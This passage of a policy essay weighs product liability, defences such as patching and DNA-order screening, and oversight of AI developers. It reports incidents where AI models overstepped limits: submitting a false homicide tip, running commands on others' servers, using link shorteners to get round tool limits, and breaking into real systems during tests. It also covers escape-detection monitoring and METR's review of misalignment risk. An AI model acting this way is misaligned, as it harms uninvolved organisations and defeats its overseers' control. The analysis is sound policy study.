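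| Factor | A lawyer cites an invented case | A chatbot gives bad pension advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The lawyer, who can look up each citation | The developer knows how the model tends to fail, but little about each user |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually, if the harm is an opponent's wasted time | A large developer can, but a small firm using its model may not |
| Will anyone sue? | The opponent can complain to the judge at once | The user may not notice for years, or may blame the market |
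| What does it cost to administer? | Fairly little, since the parties are already in court | A separate lawsuit for each user, often over a modest sum |

Penalties after the event are a reasonable way to control the lawyer's mistake. They work much less well for the pension advice, mainly because so few users would sue, and that strengthens the case for rules in advance. Penalties also work poorly for people who represent themselves, who account for most of the known court cases, because many of them do not know the risk and could not pay a large penalty. Shavell thought that society often needs both liability and regulation, since each can partly fill the other's gaps.

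Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, is more confident in liability. Like Perault, he points out that existing laws apply to AI, and he adds that judges can develop them through real disputes instead of guessing at future ones. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. That case was fairly easy because the customer could see what the chatbot had promised and what the airline refused to pay. A saver who gets poor investment advice may never discover the mistake. Chisholm accepts that a rule in advance may be justified if lawmakers can name a specific danger and show why existing law falls short. Lawmakers could use Shavell's factors to do both.

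### The EU's new liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It will apply to products that go on the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This should help people harmed by AI, because a patient injured by a hospital's dosing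 assistant has little hope of working out alone what went wrong inside it.

The developer of a general-purpose model may also have to pay for harm done by another firm's product, because the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A firm that substantially modifies a product after it goes on sale can become liable as its manufacturer. Developers and the firms that adapt their models therefore both have a reason to test them, even where no law specifies how. Exceptions to this liability include free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Companies can also generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

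For law and finance, however, the directive's biggest limit is the kind of harm it covers. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for a purely financial loss. Someone whose pension shrinks because of a chatbot's advice, or who loses a lawsuit because of an invented case, would have to rely on other law.

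### What lawsuits and incident reports reveal

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that lawsuits also reveal information that regulators lack. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises her argument, which starts with medical devices. Regulators must approve a new product before they know all its risks. If patients can sue over a danger that emerges later, the manufacturer has a reason to look for such dangers and report them to the FDA.

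The US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* generally bars patients from bringing such claims over devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. This protection does not cover devices cleared through the 510(k) route, as nearly all AI devices are. Sharkey would have courts let a lawsuit go ahead if it raises a risk that the FDA did not consider when it approved the product. This would respect the FDA's judgment about known risks without treating its approval as proof that there are no others.

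Her argument is persuasive where patients know that they have been harmed and can find a lawyer. But a lawsuit produces information only after an injury, sometimes years later. Companies may also settle claims confidentially, and then the regulator and other patients could learn very little.

Incident reports can supply some of this information sooner. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system in which companies must report a narrow set of severe AI incidents, while they and others can voluntarily report less serious ones. Medicine and transport have used such systems for decades, often including near misses. Repeated reports can reveal a pattern that no single user would recognise, so a regulator does not have to predict every failure.

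Gailmard and colleagues warn that a badly designed system can backfire. If companies must report every strange answer from a chatbot, officials may receive more reports than they can read, and the important ones may get lost. If the definition is vague or reporting mainly leads to punishment, companies may report as little as they can. (Some new laws on frontier AI already require incident reports.)

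Charlotin's database is somewhat like a voluntary reporting system, except that one researcher built it, mostly from public court decisions. It shows that invented citations are common enough to need attention and that most come from people without lawyers, which suggests that fining lawyers will not be enough. Finance has no comparable record of bad advice from chatbots, because the conversations are private and users often don't know that the advice was bad. The FCA could start one by asking a sample of consumers to share their conversations and having qualified advisers review them.

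## Can defences at the point of attack replace limits on models?

The checks on drugs, buildings and aircraft do not stop a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, but the attack still has to get past other defences. A filter can block a phishing email, and a software update can fix the flaw the attacker meant to use. If an attack requires a dangerous material, a supplier can refuse to sell it.

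If defences at the point of attack worked well enough, governments would not need to limit AI models. At present, organisations fix their software too slowly to keep up with attackers. In biology, checking orders of synthetic DNA is a promising defence, but few countries require it.

### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest heavily in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast this with "extraordinary" interventions, such as restricting which models companies can release. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

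1. It restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that has already happened. This is harder to justify if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releases, for example, burdens AI companies and their honest customers in order to stop a few criminals.
3. It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency declaration.

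Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each feature that is present.

Their practical objection is that restricting models would gain only a few months. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict downloadable models too, and probably license new releases. Even then, a much cheaper way to train models could defeat the controls and leave a country that had relied on them badly prepared.

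They also point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This shows that governments can misjudge a technology. But encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its history is less relevant to a model that can find holes in other people's systems.

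Automated bug-finding tools are a closer comparison. Programs called fuzzers feed software many unusual inputs to see what makes it crash, and they have long found far more flaws than any person could. Criminals could download fuzzers as easily as anyone else, but the tools became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's earlier security problems were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

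AI may help attackers more than fuzzers did. Fuzzers find crashes, but turning a crash into an attack takes further skilled work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can do some of this work using clues that are already public. Software projects often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but this protects users less if an agent can find the flaw from a small hint.

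### Thompson's objection

The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the car, but asks what would follow if it were wrong. Unlike a car, an AI system that could improve itself might quickly develop dangerous new abilities. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that AI is not normal, because some of its risks are unknown even to its developers. He suggests that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous, but he doesn't specify the restrictions.

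Thompson's point about surprise is a serious problem for resilience. Defences take time to build, and few organisations will pay to protect themselves against an ability that nobody expects. Surprise also makes it harder to restrict models sensibly, because a regulator can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of. But the possibility of surprise is a good reason to wait between training a model and releasing it, to give people time to find out what it can do.

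The slow spread of AI through regulated industries does not protect against attackers either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new model at once, without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that biological risks may soon follow the cybersecurity risks of the company's Mythos models, and worried that the policies now emerging were at least a year behind the technology.

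Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have neglected resilience, and they call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and thousands of local organisations to improve their defences. Restricting models is easier, since the executive branch can sometimes do it alone and the burden falls on a few companies. But Kapoor and Narayanan say that politicians who don't invest in resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

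This admission weakens the short-run case against limits on models. Kapoor and Narayanan make a good argument about which defences governments should build, but the danger of releasing a model today depends on the defences already built. Restricting models also has drawbacks. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects models that run on ordinary computers to gain today's most dangerous abilities eventually unless somebody intervenes, but says many people find the likely interventions almost as appalling as the threats.

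### Patching more slowly than attackers strike

To repair a software flaw, somebody has to discover it, the program's maintainers have to write and publish a fix, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the program has to install it. An organisation remains open to attack until it installs the patch.

Organisations have become slower at patching flaws, while attackers have become faster at exploiting them. Millares (2026), in *Dataminr*, cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the median time to patch a flaw has risen from 32 days to 43. Rapid7, a security company, measured how long a newly published flaw takes to appear on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5. These figures come from different datasets, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than five weeks.

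The real gap may be wider, because attackers can start using a flaw before officials add it to the list. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examines 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used. In 88% of these cases, organisations took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Attackers could exploit half of the flaws before their public disclosure. At that stage, installing published patches faster would not have helped, though finding the flaws first might have.

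Many flaws never get fixed. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that organisations fully repair only 26% of the flaws on the government's list, and that they had nearly 50% more of them to fix in 2025. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that exploiting a flaw was the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31% of data breaches.

Rapid7, Qualys and Tenable sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Their figures also mostly cover flaws that attackers have used, and attackers ignore many others. But a hospital cannot be sure in advance which flaws attackers will ignore.

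If AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair, attackers will have more known flaws to exploit in the meantime. Suppose a hospital learns of 10 serious flaws in its software each month and takes 43 days to patch each one. On average, it will have about 14 known, unpatched flaws at any time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, it will have about 28, unless it also halves its patching time. Faster discovery may still make the hospital safer in the long run, because the flaws were there before anyone found them and each patch removes one.

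### Who fixes what the models find?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers some evidence on how quickly software flaws are fixed after they are found. Since April 2026, it has given selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public record. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in that record by early November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

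Some of the findings were duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings were genuine, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had to read about it. Both figures could be right, since curl is only one project and a real bug is not always a security risk.

The count may understate how useful Glasswing is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that VulnCheck misreads some of Anthropic's figures. He also notes that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have quietly fixed many flaws in their own software, and those fixes would not appear in the record.

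Better filtering of AI bug reports can spare maintainers some work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub pilot with Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Maintainers must still write and test the repairs, and a faulty patch can break other programs that depend on their software.

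After that, every user has to install the patch. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as having the weakest defences. A large technology company can test a patch on spare machines and install it the same night. A small hospital may have few specialists and equipment it can't easily switch off. Kapoor and Narayanan would pay for AI-assisted security tests at such places and reward experts who find flaws there. That is sensible, but a hospital that already patches too slowly will also need money and staff to fix the flaws.

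### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology offers a better place to stop an attack, which is the sale of made-to-order DNA. Researchers buy this DNA to develop vaccines and other treatments, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus. Suppliers can check both the order and the customer's identity. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a search through more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including the sale of laboratory equipment, and none looked as promising.

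Screening is a gate, because the supplier checks the order before shipping it. It can work whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or their own training, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening.

American suppliers will soon have a stronger incentive to screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

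The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president could also change the policy. In September, California enacted a broader law, which CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) summarises. It applies however the buyer is funded, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day. But it requires suppliers to follow the 2024 federal framework, which the White House replaced a few weeks after the law was enacted.

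*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the situation in other countries, which the table shows alongside the American rules.

| Place | Legal status of screening | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers |
| California | Law enacted in September 2026 | Suppliers that make DNA in the state or sell it there |
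| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | Private suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Suppliers and customers that choose to follow it |
| China | No national policy | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

Screening coverage is hard to measure. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, and the figure weights small and large suppliers equally. Still, the figure gives little reason to think screening is close to universal.

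IFP, an American think tank, modelled an attacker's choices to estimate what share of synthetic DNA suppliers need to take part in screening. In the model, patchy screening achieved almost nothing, but the benefits rose quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers took part. IFP therefore aims for 80% by 2030. These numbers depend on guesses about how attackers would behave, since there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

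IFP estimates that the United States has about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, China 33% and the EU 11%. Mandates in all three would cover about 69% of these companies, but only 36% without China. American rules can reach beyond American companies, because foreign suppliers also want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think that a US requirement for the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

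Screening is also fairly cheap. IFP cites a British analysis in which every £1 spent on mandatory screening brought £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 FAI open letter calling for mandatory screening. These companies might well prefer a rule that applies to others, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too.

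Mandatory screening has two features that Kapoor and Narayanan associate with extraordinary interventions. It guards against a harm that has not yet happened, and it burdens suppliers who are not planning an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan support it anyway, which is reasonable because it costs little and honest customers can still buy. The same reasoning could support limiting models in ways that block few legitimate uses, such as banning them from giving detailed help with biological weapons.

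Kapoor and Narayanan also criticise restrictions on models for relying on a single chokepoint, but a country that depended on DNA screening alone would have the same problem. AI design tools can strain the screening. Monrad and colleagues (2026), whose organisation funds work on screening, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that it could become less robust than they had hoped. A U.S. Senate bill that would extend screening to private buyers calls it a short-term "stopgap".

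The defences behind it have gaps too. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, notes that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Vaccines are also slow to reach everyone. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A hospital can often restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack, but a pandemic could kill people far from the first victim before anyone has a vaccine. Prevention, including at the model, is therefore more valuable in biology than in cybersecurity. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the risks of general-purpose models and DNA screening together as matters of prevention, alongside plans for detection and response.

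### What early access gives defenders

A developer can help defenders by giving them a new model before everyone else, so that they can find flaws and publish patches before attackers have anything as good. Glasswing works this way. Testing before release might too, and Kapoor and Narayanan say it could give defenders more time to prepare. They were discussing a US executive order on voluntary testing, which was only a rumour at the time, and they put it low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

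Early access is an upstream measure because it depends on the developer delaying general release and choosing who gets the model first. Its benefits come downstream, when organisations repair their systems. It would not work if the developer published the weights on the first day, since attackers could download them too.

A delay of a few months can be quite valuable, because three months is about twice the median time to patch a flaw. An organisation that learned of a flaw at the start would normally have time to fix it. The delay achieves much less if the maintainers have not written a patch for the organisation to install. It also matters who gets access. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. A hospital benefits from Microsoft's access only if it installs Microsoft's patches.

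Delaying a model's release by a few months would accomplish less in biology. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and almost another year will pass before it takes full effect. A three-month delay would end long before then. Governments therefore need to start on these defences before a dangerous model appears, or restrict the model for much longer than Kapoor and Narayanan think is practical.

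Developers can also help DNA suppliers screen orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The mark could help a supplier judge whether an order is safe to ship. But it helps only if the design tool adds it, and suppliers cannot make AI developers do so.

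## Which harms arise before release or across many uses at once?

A check on a finished product starts when a company wants to sell or use it, and normally covers that product alone. Such a check can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. It can also miss a fault that hundreds of products share, or an effect that is too small to measure in any one user but adds up over millions.

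Someone who oversees the developer is better placed to notice these harms. But in 2026 even the developers were slow to notice some of them, and outside reviewers found one company's evidence of safety far from adequate.

### A false tip and more serious accidents

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The tip included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

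The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). This defence at the receiving end worked, but it didn't reveal who had sent the tip. The police learned that only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip*, 2026), 81 days after the event. Authorities described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident and called it "unacceptable" (One News Page, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). If the tip had been more convincing, detectives could have spent weeks on it.

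Anthropic disclosed this case and several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also run commands on other people's servers, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In most cases the model could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

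These tests used the live internet. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that AI companies normally run public tests of web searching there because the web is hard to imitate realistically. Anthropic also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of revealing it. Repeating tasks this way is good testing practice, but on the live internet the rare misbehaviour will probably affect somebody.

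Other accidents that year were more serious.

| What the testers were doing | What went wrong | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner built for Anthropic | In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems | 30 July and 9 September |
| A cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations | 4 August |
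| A scientific analysis at Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run a calculation there | 9 October |

In the first case, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the exercises incorrectly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models was an internal research model, so a rule that applies only when a company sells a product would not have covered it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

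Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because customers do not normally tell Claude to carry out cyberattacks. That does not help the organisations whose systems the models had already entered. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked.

The British case is awkward for supporters of upstream regulation because the institute was doing the kind of testing they want more of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, then its standard practice, and that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general-release models. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities could therefore cause more accidents unless it also covers how developers and officials run the tests.

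Drug regulation already requires a company to get permission before it gives people an experimental drug, and the volunteers agree to the risk. Nobody asked the Philadelphia police or the university for consent before involving them in a test of an AI model. A comparable rule for AI might limit internet access, require someone to monitor risky tests live, and set a deadline for telling anyone affected.

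Anthropic has done some of this without waiting for a law. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, then blocks the action and alerts a person. Cutting off web access makes accidents less likely but may also make the tests less realistic, so customers could discover problems that the tests would otherwise have found.

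Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. Anthropic has considered whether a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. It raised this as a threat to assess, not as something that had happened. If it did happen, later checks could be affected too, because a hospital that relied on the altered safety results would have little chance of noticing.

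### Dangerous knowledge before any product

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

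This went well beyond what Anthropic had announced in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the later findings "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but that in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

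No check on an end use could have dealt with this, because there was no end use. The danger comes from what the companies now know and from models that might rediscover it. Someone who stole the findings or the models could do harm even if neither company released anything. The risk therefore depends on how well the companies guard their secrets and how quickly they warn others. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A less responsible developer might not do so unless the law required it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed rules on large developers would suit this case well, because they could cover a company's security before it has a product.

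The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These are good reasons to let the testing continue, but they do not justify leaving security and reporting to each company's judgment.

Everyone else still has to replace the weak cryptography, and they may do it as slowly as they patch software. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have many experts and know what the weaknesses are, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A small hospital will probably take longer. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses let them be read.

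### One fault in many products

Suppose 50 companies each build a medical, legal or financial product, and each product has a 2% chance of a serious fault. On average, one of the 50 will be faulty. If the products are unrelated, there is almost no chance that all 50 will be faulty. If they all depend on one model, and any fault would come from that model, there is a 2% chance that all 50 will be faulty. A regulator who examines a single product will find the same 2% risk either way.

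Failures can do much more harm when they happen at the same time. When one hospital's software breaks down, patients can go to another hospital, unless that hospital uses the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. An update to a popular AI model could cause trouble in a similar way, although AI did not cause the CrowdStrike outage.

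Shared faults can also hurt the same people repeatedly. If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,000, will be rejected by all five. If all five use the same model in the same way, the figure is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

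*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems made unrelated mistakes. In the invented example, the result would be 625. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how the researchers had adapted the model. Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee identical mistakes, and a regulator would need to test the finished products together to find out how much their mistakes overlap.

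In *Ecosystem-level analysis of deployed machine learning reveals homogeneous outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial AI services that process images, speech and text. They found that some people got a wrong result from every available service, and that improvements to a single service rarely helped these people.

Even a more accurate model can make things worse if everybody adopts it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a mathematical model of two employers. If both rank applicants with the same algorithm, the second employer chooses the best remaining person on the first employer's list, which contains the same errors. With separate rankings, the second employer might spot a good applicant whom the first had underrated. For some levels of accuracy, this advantage outweighs the better algorithm's lower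 error rate, and both employers would hire better people if both stopped using the shared algorithm. But neither has a reason to stop alone. The paper proves that this can happen but does not show that it is common.

Sharing a model also makes faults easier to catch, because many people examine it. If 20 downstream developers each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The model's developer could then correct it once for everybody. This works only if the firm that notices the fault reports it and the developer passes on the warning. A firm that quietly fixes its own product leaves the other 19 exposed, so a duty to report serious faults to the model's developer could do more good than another round of product tests.

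### Small effects on many people

Persuasion is the best-studied example of a harm that may be too small to see in one person. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If a chatbot this persuasive quietly favoured one side in politics, it might seem able to change many people's minds.

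*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of roughly that possibility, which found a much smaller effect. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

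The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when somebody discusses a subject with it, but it appears to change few minds by slipping arguments into other conversations. One plausible reason is that most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. The size of the harm therefore depends on how often people have long political conversations with AI. It also depends on whether covert persuasion works better on subjects that people know less about, which an experiment on a single policy can't show.

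A 1-point effect could still matter in a close election if it reached most voters and pushed them all the same way, but it would be very hard to detect by testing a product on users. Suppose a regulator gave half the people in a trial a slanted chatbot and the other half an ordinary one, then asked everyone whether they supported a policy. If about half would support it anyway, the trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce that number, but few companies would run such a trial for each political topic.

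Testing the chatbot itself would be much cheaper. An auditor could have it discuss the same policy in thousands of simulated conversations, with users who hold different views, and see whether it kept pushing one side. This could reveal a slant before anyone uses the product, though not how many people it would persuade. The auditor should test the finished chatbot as well as the underlying model, because a downstream developer could add the slant with a few lines of hidden instructions. So preventing this harm is not always the model developer's job, even though tests on users are likely to miss it.

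### Can outsiders check a developer?

Overseeing a developer works only if somebody can find out what its models are doing, and Anthropic's search for accidents shows how difficult that is. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test records and found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because the scan had overlooked some records. Anthropic found those records, and the break-in, in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models.

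Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. This was sensible, but Claude may have overlooked the kinds of misbehaviour that other Claude models fail to recognise as wrong.

METR (2026) published a broader assessment in October, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling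 out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR could also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. A hospital or bank that reads only the public report could not know this. People can therefore learn things from upstream oversight that they would not learn from any check on their own products, provided that the reviewers can see confidential material and publish their conclusions.

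But even with access, METR could not rule out the danger, and a law that only required developers to publish risk reports would achieve less than METR's review did. METR's reassurance also may not last. If the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

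## Should rules follow the product or the process that made it?

A law that makes AI developers publish risk reports requires them to think about the risks and write down what they will do about them, but it does not tell them how to build a model or how safe it must be. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer treat rules like this as one of several options. A firm plans its work, acts, and produces some output, and a government can set rules at any of these stages.

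Suppose a government wants safer fruit juice. A rule on output might limit the bacteria in each bottle, while a rule on actions might require every maker to heat its juice to a certain temperature. A rule on planning would require each maker to work out where bacteria could get in, decide how to stop them, and record what it did.

Rules on output are product-based, while rules on actions and planning are process-based. An output rule lets each maker find its own cheapest method, but it works only if somebody can measure the result. A rule on actions avoids that problem, but the regulator has to know a method that suits every maker. Coglianese and Lazer favour rules on planning, known as management-based regulation, when firms differ too much for a single method and their output is hard to measure. These rules still have some force, since a firm can face penalties for having no plan or for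 ignoring the one it has (*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, 2020).

### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is a good candidate for management-based regulation. Guardrails work on a road whose route is known, but AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to set rules for each one. For example, under a ban on racial data in AI models, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might stop its developer from checking for this.

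Under a "leash", each firm would record what its AI is for, list the ways it could fail, test for those failures and keep watching for new ones after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum would keep ordinary performance tests for narrow products, so an AI braking system would have to pass the same test as any other brakes. Their case for requiring this kind of planning is therefore strongest for general-purpose models.

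They cite evidence that planning rules have worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after similar rules were introduced for food safety. This is encouraging, but officials could tell whether those plans were working by measuring the pollution and counting the illnesses. It would be much harder to tell whether a developer's plan had made a general-purpose model safer.

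The main weakness of the approach is that it relies on the firm's own diligence. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may "go through the motions", for instance by filling in the same template every year and changing nothing. They therefore want audits, but note that auditors can't do much without information about how the firm trained and tested its AI. Even a serious effort may not be enough, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed.

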